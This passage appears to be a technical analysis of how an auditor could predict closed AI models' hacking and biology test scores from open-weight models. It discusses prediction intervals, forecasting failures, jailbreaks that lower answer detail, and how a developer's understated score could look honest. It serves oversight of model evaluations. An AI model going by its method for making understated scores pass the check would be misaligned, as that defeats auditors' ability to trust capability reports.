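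CAISI's two lag estimates are also imprecise, so they are only weak evidence that the cyber lag is shorter. The whole difference between them comes from matching GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 for one lag and Opus 4.6 for the other, and those two models came out about two months apart. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, about one and a half standard errors below the 46% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6 in May.

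Comparing gaps in index points is a poor way for an auditor to settle the question. CAISI fitted its general and cyber scales separately, so a point on one has no fixed value on the other. Epoch AI scales the Cyber ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, regardless of how fast cyber skill has improved. Lags in months avoid this problem because rescaling an index affects open-weight and closed models alike and doesn't change their order.

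### Biology: willingness and ability

There is much less published evidence on biology than on cyber. Apart from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the available comparisons of open-weight and closed models mostly measure whether a model will answer a dangerous question, not whether its answer would help. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, so an auditor can't use the cyber lag as an estimate for biology.

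CAISI gave several models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer could score as well as a correct one. It also left the American models' safeguards on for this test, so a closed model that knew every answer but refused to give any would have scored zero.

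CAISI separated willingness from ability more carefully in cyber, switching off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests and measuring refusals separately. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. A refusal rate for one kind of request therefore doesn't predict the rate for another, even within the same field.

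An auditor who treated answer rates as a measure of ability could mistake a closed model's refusals for deliberate underperformance.

Using jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) to get past refusals can introduce a different error. In CAISI's biology and cyber tests, public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a tester who used them could record too low a score for a model that would have answered well without them. With open weights, the tester can instead fine-tune the model to stop refusing, but would need to check that the training had not damaged the model's knowledge.

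The closest evidence on ability comes from ordinary science tests. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience's olympiad problems in the same three subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. These gaps are small, and each score has a standard error of about 2 or 3 points.

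An auditor could therefore expect the best open-weight models to come close to closed ones on tests of written biological knowledge. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on hazardous-biology questions closely followed general capability. But GPQA-Diamond scores are near the ceiling, and neither science test has a separate biology score. Neither measures whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, which would matter more than written knowledge to someone trying to grow a pathogen.

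## How uncertainty grows beyond the strongest open-weight model

Even if open-weight and closed models follow the same S-shaped curve at every level of capability, the auditor's prediction for a closed model would still be uncertain, because individual models scatter around the curve and the auditor has only a handful of models from which to estimate its position. With eleven open-weight models and a plausible amount of scatter, a prediction of 50% for GPT-5.5 has a 95% interval of about 20% to 80%. Extrapolation accounts for only part of that width, since the interval already runs from 28% to 72% in the middle of the calibration range.

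### The prediction-interval formula

On the logit scale, the auditor fits a straight line to n open-weight models. Call their average index value x̄ and the closed model's index value x0. Sxx is the sum of the models' squared distances from x̄, so it is large when the calibration set is spread out. The standard error of the prediction, in logits, is:

s·√(1 + 1/n + (x0 − x̄)²/Sxx)

The quantity s is the typical distance between a model's logit and the line. The auditor estimates it by squaring each model's distance, adding the squares, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root.

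Each term under the root is the variance of one error, in units of s²:

- **1** is the closed model's own scatter. Even an auditor who knew the line perfectly would not expect a new model to fall exactly on it.
- **1/n** is the error in the line's height. The line passes through the average of the n logits, and that average has variance s²/n.
- **(x0 − x̄)²/Sxx** is the error in the line's steepness. The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the logits, with weights (x − x̄)/Sxx. Squaring and adding the weights gives 1/Sxx, so the slope has variance s²/Sxx. An error in slope then moves the prediction in proportion to its distance from x̄.

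The variances add because the errors are uncorrelated. The closed model was not used in the fit, and in a least-squares fit the error in the line's height at x̄ is uncorrelated with the error in its slope.

To get a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating s from few models. The value is 2.26 for eleven models, compared with 1.96 for a very large set. The auditor then converts both ends of the interval from logits back to percentages.

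The formula assumes that s is the same everywhere on the line, but the statistical model Epoch AI uses for the ECI does not. In that model, a benchmark's scatter grows in logits as scores approach 0% or 100%, even though it shrinks in percentage points. A scatter of 0.4 logits at a score of 50% becomes about 0.67 at 10%. A single value of s is therefore only a rough approximation if most of the calibration set scores poorly on the dangerous-capability test.

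### Eleven open-weight models and GPT-5.5

The May 2026 edition of the ECI from Epoch AI includes these open-weight models:

| Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 140.79 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 141.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek | 142.19 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 144.61 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 145.60 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | Alibaba | 145.81 |
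| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.46 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 146.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.22 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.60 |

Their mean is 145.75 and Sxx is 116.8. The scatter s depends on the dangerous-capability test, and this example assumes it is 0.4 logits.

There is some support for a value of that size. The prior in Epoch AI's index model gives a typical benchmark a scatter of about 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, or roughly 0.4 logits. Scores on real hacking tests may scatter more. In CAISI's Cybench results, gpt-oss beat Kimi K2 Thinking despite being 4.8 points lower on the index. With the slope of 0.134 from the five invented models, K2 Thinking should have been 0.64 logits ahead, but it was 0.39 behind. If s were 0.4, two models would miss their expected difference by at least that much only about 7% of the time. One pair of models isn't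 conclusive, but it suggests that 0.4 is not a pessimistic choice.

The table gives the interval around a predicted score of 50% at three places on the index:

| Place on the index | ECI | Multiplier on s | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the eleven models | 145.75 | 1.04 | 28–72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 1.18 | 26–74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.22 | 1.56 | 20–80% |

At GPT-5.5, the terms under the square root are 1 for the model's own scatter, 0.09 for uncertainty in the line's height and 1.33 for uncertainty in its steepness. Steepness is the largest source of error there, but the standard error is only about 1.5 times its value at the mean because the variances are added before the square root is taken.

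The predicted score is 50% in every row so that the rows differ only in distance. A rising curve would normally predict a higher score for GPT-5.5 than for the average open-weight model. If it predicted 80%, the interval would be 49–94%, so a reported score of 55% would be well below the prediction but still inside the interval.

Uncertainty grows in a similar way in a published forecast. Epoch AI fitted a line to the ECI scores of 13 record-setting reasoning models against their release dates and gave a 90% prediction interval for the next record. The interval is about 6.1 index points wide in mid-2025, the middle of the data, and 8.0 points wide on June 9, 2026, the date of the last model in the fit. By December 3, 2026, almost six months later, it is 9.8 points wide, so the mid-2025 width is nearly two-thirds of the December width.

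Epoch built this interval by resampling the benchmark scores 500 times, refitting the index and the line each time, and adding the models' scatter around each line. The refits account for noise in the benchmark scores, but Epoch did not add the formula's terms for the line's height and steepness. Calculated from the 13 release dates, those terms would increase the scatter by about a quarter on December 3, so the published interval is probably too narrow that far out.

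### Fewer models, a narrower range or a larger gap

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the GPT-5.5 example. The scatter stays at 0.4 logits and the predicted score at 50%.

| Change | Multiplier on s | t value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 2.26 | 20–80% |
| Five models across the same range | 1.84 | 3.18 | 9–91% |
| Without the three weakest models | 2.02 | 2.45 | 12–88% |
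| Double the index gap (13.2 points) | 2.05 | 2.26 | 14–86% |
| Three more models within the range | 1.49 | 2.18 | 21–79% |
| Unlimited models | 1.00 | 1.96 | 31–69% |

The five models are gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. Using so few models increases the uncertainty mainly by raising the t value, because five models give a poor estimate of s.

Although gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 are old and far from the frontier, including them narrows the interval because they provide the data at the lower end of the line. Dropping them reduces Sxx from 117 to 40 and widens the interval slightly more than doubling the index gap would.

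The three additional models are Kimi K2 (September 2025), DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and MiniMax-M2.5, which the May edition also places between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6. Adding them barely narrows the interval. Even an unlimited number of models would leave it at 31–69%, because the closed model can still deviate from a perfectly known line.

The assumed scatter, s, matters more than most of these changes. With the original eleven models, halving s from 0.4 to 0.2 narrows the interval to 33–67%, and doubling s to 0.8 widens the interval to 6–94%. Part of s is chance variation in test scores. On a 40-task test, this variation has a standard deviation of about 0.32 logits at a score of 50%, which would account for more than 60% of the variance if s is 0.4.

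Adding one strong new open-weight model can narrow the prediction interval for a closed model more than adding several average ones. In Epoch AI's September edition, Kimi K3 scores 157.33 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.67. Adding K3 to the eleven models doubles Sxx, from 124 to 251, and narrows the interval for GPT-5.5 from 19–81% to 24–76%. But the fitted line then depends heavily on K3. If a faulty set-up lowered K3's measured score by one logit, for example from 50% to 27%, the prediction for GPT-5.5 would drop by 0.6 logits, from 50% to 35%.

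K3 is not enough to predict the newest closed models' capabilities precisely. Claude Fable 5.2 is almost 17 points above K3, and extrapolating to it from the twelve models gives an interval of roughly 14–86%, even if the same curve holds up to that level.

### Errors in the index values

Each index value is an estimate whose precision depends on which tests the model has taken, but the formula treats it as exact. *A benchmark is a sensor* divides a benchmark's scatter by the steepness of its curve to find how precisely one score determines a model's ECI. A score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, with a wider margin of 4 because the curve is almost flat there. According to the post, its noise assumption works poorly near the ends of the curve, so the second figure is rougher.

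Errors in the index values make the fitted line too flat. Some models look strongest partly because their index values are too high, and some look weakest partly because theirs are too low. These errors spread the points along the index axis without changing the models' dangerous-capability scores, so the same rise in scores seems to take more index points.

If the errors are independent, the fitted slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of the variance in index values that reflects real differences between models. The eleven index values have a variance of 11.7 (Sxx divided by 10). Errors with a standard deviation of 2 points would account for 4 of that, leaving 7.7 for real differences. The fitted slope would then be about 66% of the true one.

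Because dangerous-capability scores rise with the index, a line that is too flat underpredicts the scores of stronger models. If the true slope were 0.134, the prediction for GPT-5.5 would be 0.57 logits too low. An auditor who should have predicted 80% would predict 69%, so a developer who reported 69% when the honest score was 80% would seem to match the curve exactly.

The typical error may be less than two points. For these eleven models, the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's September data imply an average error of about 1.3 points, ranging from 0.8 for Kimi K2.5 to 2.3 for gpt-oss-120b. Errors of that size would flatten the slope by about 14% and lower a correct prediction of 80% to 76%. But the intervals come from resampling benchmark results, so they can't be used to tell whether a developer trained its model for those benchmarks.

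The flattened line gives the right answer in one case, when the auditor wants to predict the score of another open-weight model from the same range with the same kind of index error. Its slope then allows for the chance that a high index value is partly luck. The line does not suit GPT-5.5, which is more than 6 points above the best of the eleven models, because luck is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

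Error in the closed model's own index score matters less. GPT-5.5's interval in September implies an error of about 1.5 points. At a slope of 0.134 logits per point, that adds 0.2 logits of uncertainty, which raises the standard error of the prediction only from 0.63 to 0.66.

Errors that all models share affect the prediction even less. If every index value, including the closed model's, is 2 points too high, the line moves 2 points along the index and the prediction stays the same. If the scale is stretched by 10%, the slope falls, but the closed model's distance from the others grows by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

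Much of the uncertainty in the May edition seems to be shared between models. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, yet Epoch AI gave it an interval of 146.4 to 157.6. Kimi K2.6's interval was almost 11 points wide, while the interval for the average gap between open-weight and closed models was 4 points wide. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the error they share. Epoch now reports each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores have no uncertainty.

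Comparing editions also helps to separate shared from individual errors. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 nano and the April 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash all score between 1.0 and 1.2 points lower than in the May edition, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 2.6 points lower. About 1 point of each drop looks like a shift in the whole scale around that level. The rest of Haiku's drop is specific to Haiku and would distort a slope if Haiku were in the calibration set.

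### Related models count for less than independent ones

The eleven models come from only five developers, with four from Z.ai and three from Moonshot. Models from one developer often share training data, methods or even an earlier version of the same model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 each have 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active at a time. Equal size doesn't prove that the three share components, but treating them as unrelated would be unwise. If something in Moonshot's training makes K2.5 better at hacking than expected from its index value, K2.6 probably has the same advantage.

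If half the variance around the line comes from effects shared by models from the same developer, the eleven models determine the line's height only about as precisely as six unrelated models would. The slope estimate loses less precision in this set because Z.ai's models range from 141.38 to 149.94, so an advantage shared by those models would raise the line at both ends and hardly tilt it.

Moonshot's models affect the slope of the line because two of the three are near the top of the range. If all three scored 0.4 logits higher than comparable models from other developers, the prediction for GPT-5.5 would rise from 50% to 61%. That is an error of 0.46 logits, which is larger than the advantage that caused it.

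The auditor would also know less about s. Eleven related models may lie close to the line just because they resemble one another, and a closed model from a sixth developer could lie further from it. A cautious shortcut is to choose the t value as if there were five models, one for each developer. This widens the interval for GPT-5.5 from 20–80% to 12–88%.

Model families can differ in slope as well as height. Ho and colleagues measured how much capability rose with computing power in three generations of Meta's Llama models, using four models from each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the team could not explain why the last, for Llama 3.1, was so much lower. The auditor needs a different relationship, but these results show that a slope measured within one family may not carry over even to the same company's next one. An auditor who added a dozen sizes of one model would get a large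 n and a small s without learning much about other developers' models.

### Curves that agree inside the range and diverge beyond it

All the intervals so far assume that the auditor fitted the right curve, but the calibration set may be unable to show which curve is right. For example, the auditor might have to choose between two curves for the same hacking test. One levels off at 100%, with a slope of 0.15 and a midpoint at an ECI of 155. The other levels off at 60%, because 40% of the tasks are impossible, and has a slope of 0.19 and a midpoint at 149.2, where it reaches 30%. Both curves are invented, but the lower ceiling is within the range that ExploitGym estimates for its own test.

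| ECI | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140.79 (gpt-oss-120b) | 10.6% | 10.1% | 0.5 points |
| 145.75 (mean of the eleven) | 20.0% | 20.5% | 0.5 points |
| 151.60 (Kimi K2.6) | 37.5% | 36.7% | 0.8 points |
| 158.22 (GPT-5.5) | 62% | 51% | 11 points |
| 164.84 (double the index gap) | 81% | 57% | 24 points |

The curves stay within 1 percentage point of each other for all eleven open-weight models. A scatter of 0.4 logits moves a score of 20% by about 6 points, so the auditor could not tell the curves apart by how well they fit. They can agree this closely because every model in the set scores below 40%, where a steeper curve with a low ceiling looks much like a shallower curve with a high one.

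Ho and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they estimated how hard each benchmark is. To measure the uncertainty, they moved each estimate away from its best value until the overall fit became 5% worse. The estimates for the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well, could move much further than the others, because many different positions of the curve fitted the low scores almost equally well.

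With eleven models, the curve with the 100% ceiling has a 95% prediction interval of 41–97% at an ECI of 164.84, which includes the other curve's prediction of 57%. With a hundred models spread over the same range, the interval would shrink to 64–92% and exclude 57%, but the two curves would still fit about equally well. If the true ceiling were 60%, an honest developer would report about 57%, and an auditor using the curve with the 100% ceiling would be more confident in wrongly judging that score suspiciously low because of the larger calibration set.

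## Sudden jumps and past forecasting errors

The prediction intervals in the previous section assume that the fitted curve still holds for stronger models. Researchers have tested this by fitting a curve to weaker models and comparing its predictions with the held-out scores of stronger ones. Predictions based on a capability score typically missed by about 7 percentage points, on ordinary benchmarks and over short periods. The largest misses came when developers changed how they trained models. Those predictions were too low, and a prediction that is too low can make an understated score look accurate.

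### Tests that hid the stronger models

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, and used them to predict the performance of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and simple arithmetic. Earlier work had described models as jumping suddenly from guessing to competence on these tasks. With many models on one plot, the jumps looked like steep S-curves, and capability scores predicted the stronger models' performance far better than training compute did. For arithmetic, the team had to fit the curve to even weaker models, because many of the 47 were already nearly perfect, which would have made the prediction trivial.

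Their closest match to the four-step check used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. The team hid the scores of the top tenth of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and predicted them accurately from much weaker models. But these are only three predictions, and the wider set of models included closed as well as open ones.

The team also published its formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the forecasts were reasonably accurate.

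The failures are more useful to an auditor:

- On a task that asks models to write words in phonetic symbols, the stronger models did not follow the predicted trend. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of the benchmarks behind their capability scores covered the skill.
- When they hid a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead of a tenth, the curve predicted scores that were too low.
- On the Persian questions, few of the weaker models did better than guessing, so the confidence interval was wide.

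The choice of models mattered more than their number. Twelve models picked to cover a wide range of abilities predicted about as well as all 47, while 16 picked at random did much worse.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted curves to the earlier groups and predicted the next group's performance on six benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for each predictor in percentage points, measured as the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

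| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| First principal component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating, based on human preferences | 8.0 points |
| Training compute | 10.2 points |
| Release date | 14.6 points |

Near a score of 50%, 6.8 points is about 0.27 logits, less than the scatter of 0.4 assumed in the previous section. That is mildly reassuring, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, and none of the six benchmarks involved hacking. Release date was the worst predictor partly because developers keep releasing small, weak models alongside their best ones.

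Tests that hide models at random are much easier to pass. Ho and colleagues used their capability number to predict the length of task that models can finish, and it accounted for 85% of the variation. But they fitted the line to a random 60% of the models, so most of the hidden models probably fell between models used in the fit.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) shows that benchmark scores are harder to predict when the models being predicted are all stronger than those the prediction method learned from. The paper compares ways to estimate a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions, using other models' results to learn which questions are most informative. When the methods learned only from the weakest 50% or 70% of models and had to predict the top 30%, all but one did worse than averaging the model's results on a random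 sample of questions, because the patterns they had learned from weak models were misleading for strong ones.

### Forecasts for early 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future benchmark scores by extending the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings and converting the ratings into scores. In the backtest, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points for the best models of each period. The outcomes below come from Anthropic's own reports, as listed in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

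| Forecast, assuming strong elicitation | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 | 87% | 80.8% (Opus 4.6, February) |
| Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | April 2026 (Mythos Preview, 93.9%) |
| Date of 90% on Cybench | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | April 2026 at the latest (Mythos Preview, 100%) |

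The software forecast was good. It was about 6 points too high for January and about a month early for the 90% mark. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 89.6% on SWE-bench Verified, just short of that mark, but CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers'.

The hacking forecast greatly underestimated progress. Models passed 90% on Cybench at least eight months before the central estimate, at the early edge of the 95% interval. The team had predicted 66% for January. Interpolating linearly in logits from there to 90% in December gives about 75% for April, 25 points below Mythos Preview's score. That miss is more than two and a half times the typical error in the backtest.

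Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. Nearly all their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering, and they noted that reasoning models could make their forecasts too conservative. They also pointed out that far less effort had gone into eliciting hacking skills than coding skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their simple tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up. The difference is 1.2 logits, or about 9 index points on the curve fitted to the five invented models. Poor elicitation can therefore make an auditor underestimate a model by as much as the average gap between open-weight and closed models.

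### Predicting newer and closed models

The most direct recent test is *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which examines whether the way a model solves easy tasks reveals how well it would do on harder ones. It uses models from one half-year as references to try to predict the withheld hard-task results of models from the next. For recent periods it uses mostly open-weight models, because closed models rarely show their full reasoning.

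The best method had an AI judge compare transcripts from two models at a time. Its average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models. The three other methods, which scored each transcript separately or used features such as its length, had larger errors the further a new model's ability was above the strongest reference model's, but the pairwise method did not.

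The judge also beat the baseline for all six closed models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with reasoning hidden. Those results cover only coding. The judge again did well on the study's two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and one other, but only on the main set of mostly open-weight models.

Even this method failed badly on the first reasoning models. In early 2025, judges working from older reference models underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If a unit equals one logit, as in CAISI's formula, the judges underestimated the models' odds of success by a factor of 8 to 20. The average squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar style of the transcripts explains only part of the failure.

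The four-step check partly protects against this kind of jump. If a new training method raises general benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities together, the closed model moves up the index and the curve predicts a higher score. The check fails when dangerous capabilities rise faster than the index.

There is also some evidence that closed models follow an S-curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits curves to the best GPQA-Diamond scores that models reach at each level of training compute. For closed models whose compute is known, a plain S-curve was much the same as a more flexible curve. But both were fitted to existing scores on a science test, so the result is weak evidence about extrapolation.

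### How far Claude Mythos Preview departed from the trend

The best-known recent jump in hacking skill came with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

*How good is Mythos?* argues that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tied on AISI's tests. Epoch AI's explanation is that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the early one was close to GPT-5.5. On AISI's simulated corporate network, the early version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. Ten attempts are too few to separate those rates with confidence, but the later version also did better on newer, harder exploit tests. An auditor would need to know which version the developer's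 score is for.

The seven-month error is relative to a forecast based on release date. It equals about 8 points on the general index, which usually rises 14 points a year. On the invented curve, an auditor who had predicted a score of 50% from the release date would have seen about 75%. But the four-step check uses general capability instead of release dates, and Mythos Preview was also stronger in general.

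Estimates of Mythos Preview's gain in general capability differ. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months' worth of progress on the general index in two months. That would put the model at least six months ahead of schedule in general capability, which would account for most of its seven-month lead on Epoch AI's cyber trend. *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the writer Ramez Naam found the model broke only Anthropic's own trend on the general index. Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview moved them narrowly ahead. Epoch AI's cyber trend covers all developers, so on Naam's reading most of the seven-month lead would still need a separate explanation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

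Comparing two models on the same index avoids the argument about trends. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that Mythos Preview scores 158.3 and Opus 4.8 scores 155.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. That version includes private benchmarks, so 158.3 is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 158.2 on Epoch AI's public index. With the slope of 0.134 from the invented curve, Mythos Preview's 2.8-point lead should multiply the odds of success by about 1.5. The first three rows below are CAISI's measurements and the last is Anthropic's.

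| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 80.1% | 60.7% | 2.6 |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 38.1% | 2.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6% | 48.4% | 2.0 |
| Complete working exploits for Firefox | 70.8% | 8.8% | 25 |

On CAISI's two hacking tests, Mythos Preview scored about 0.3 to 0.4 logits higher than its general score implies, which is within the ordinary scatter between two models. Its lead on PortBench, which involves no hacking, was at least as large. One likely explanation is that the internal index understates the model's lead in all kinds of hard software work, since Anthropic computed the index scores from only 11 benchmarks.

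The Firefox result is far outside ordinary scatter. For a lead of 2.8 points to produce a ratio of 25, the curve would need a slope of about 1.15, more than five times that of ARC-AGI, the steep benchmark described earlier. Measured in logits, general capability accounts for about half of Mythos Preview's lead on CAISI's two hacking tests, but only about an eighth of its lead in complete Firefox exploits.

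### A milestone that no open-weight score could predict

A joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) shows what an auditor would face with a milestone of this kind. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. (CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, so an auditor should take all scores from one source.) The benchmark's highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

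A model that fails all 41 tasks may still have a true success rate above zero. If it had a 3% chance of success on each task, it would still fail all 41 more than a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in 41 tasks rule out only rates above about 7%.

A fitted curve needs some scores above zero. If K3 and every weaker open-weight model score zero, a lower curve always fits better, so the fitting procedure keeps moving the midpoint towards infinity. Many statistical packages prevent this by adding a penalty for extreme values, but the sensible-looking number they return then comes from the penalty, not from the models' scores.

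The next table extrapolates from K3 to a closed model that scores 5.2 index points higher, the size of Fable 5's lead. It uses a shallow slope like WeirdML's, the slope from the invented example, and a steep slope like ARC-AGI's.

| Assumed starting point for K3 | Slope 0.08 | Slope 0.134 | Slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score of 32% | 42% | 49% | 58% |
| Code-execution rate of 7% | 10% | 13% | 18% |
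| Code-execution rate of 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% |

The strongest closed models' actual code-execution rate was 49%, but the steepest of these curves predicts only 18%, even from the highest plausible starting point. If a developer had reported 10% for a model whose true rate was 49%, the auditor would not have been suspicious.

The partial-credit score does better because it counts progress below the top step, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. K3's 32% is near the steep middle of the curve, where a score measures ability most precisely. The curves for easy and hard steps also have different midpoints, so averaging them gives a gentler curve.

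A full exploit requires every step to work. If an exploit takes five independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time completes about 3% of exploits, while one that succeeds 87% of the time completes about half. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in complete exploits.

The simulated corporate network shows the same contrast. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The averages for the two open-weight models, K3 and GLM-5.2, are well separated, so an auditor can use them to extrapolate. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

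Partial credit can't fully replace the code-execution milestone, which is likely to be what matters for a safety plan. Code execution earns full marks on a task, so a model's ExploitBench score is an upper limit on the share of tasks where it achieved code execution. The score sets no lower limit. For example, K3 scored 32% without achieving code execution on any task. To predict the milestone, the auditor needs at least one model that has reached it.

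Open-weight models have since begun to supply such data. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. These results come from a different test, and GLM-5.3 had special training in hacking, so an auditor can't simply add them to K3's ExploitBench results. But they show that the code-execution curve for open-weight models need not stay at zero for long.

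### Scatter among the strongest closed models

Even with a well-fitted curve, strong closed models can differ widely from one another. CAISI's results for three of them, with standard errors, were:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 ± 1.1% | 40.7 ± 1.1% | 38.1 ± 1.1% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 ± 2.8% | 70.5 ± 2.7% | 48.4 ± 3.0% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench and trails it by 4.9 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The 4.9-point difference could be chance, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors. But the gap between the models changes by 0.89 logits from one test to the other, which is more than four times the standard error of that change. The ranking can also change within a benchmark. R&D World reports that on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview built 157 intended exploits and GPT-5.5 built 120, yet GPT-5.5 led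 by 22 to 12 on the operating-system kernel. The two models used different software tools there, which may explain part of the reversal.

These results offer a rough check on the scatter of 0.4 logits assumed in the previous section. After adjusting for each model's average ability on CAISI's two tests and for each test's difficulty, the six scores still scatter by about 0.35 logits. The scatter around a curve based on general capability is probably larger, because this calculation removes any advantage a model has on both hacking tests.

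A narrower cyber index would not solve the problem. Suppose an auditor knew Mythos Preview's scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, but knew GPT-5.5's score only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it had a small lead. If the auditor assumed that lead carried over to ExploitBench, they would predict that GPT-5.5 scores about 63% there. CAISI measured 40.7%, so a developer that honestly reported that figure would appear to be 22 points short of the prediction.

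## Why closed models may follow a different curve

Closed models might do systematically better or worse on dangerous-capability tests than open-weight models with the same general capability. This difference, called the class offset, doesn't depend on the index gap. It could therefore make the prediction wrong even if an open-weight model matched the best closed one and the auditor no longer had to extend the curve.

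### The offset in the equation

To allow for a class offset, the auditor adds a term to the straight line:

logit(p) = a + b·x + c·z

Here z is 0 for an open-weight model and 1 for a closed one, and c is the class offset in logits. If c is positive, closed models score higher than the open-weight curve predicts.

In a calibration set of open-weight models, z is 0 for every model, so the offset c is always multiplied by zero. A c of −1 fits the data exactly as well as +1, and adding more open-weight models doesn't help estimate it.

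The auditor can't get c from the developer's report either. If the developer understates the score by u logits, the reported logit is a + b·x + c − u, so the auditor learns only c − u. A report 0.5 logits below the curve could come from an honest developer if c is −0.5, or from one understating the score by 1 logit if c is +0.5. To separate c from u, someone other than the developer has to measure a closed model.

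The table shows what happens if the auditor ignores c and predicts a score of 50%:

| True class offset (logits) | Honest score | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | An honest report looks 12 points too low |
| 0 | 50% | None |
| +0.5 | 62% | A report 12 points too low matches the prediction |
| +1.0 | 73% | A report 23 points too low matches the prediction |

With the slope of 0.134 from the invented example, an offset of 0.5 logits causes as large a prediction error as misplacing the closed model by 3.7 index points.

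### Rough estimates from outside tests

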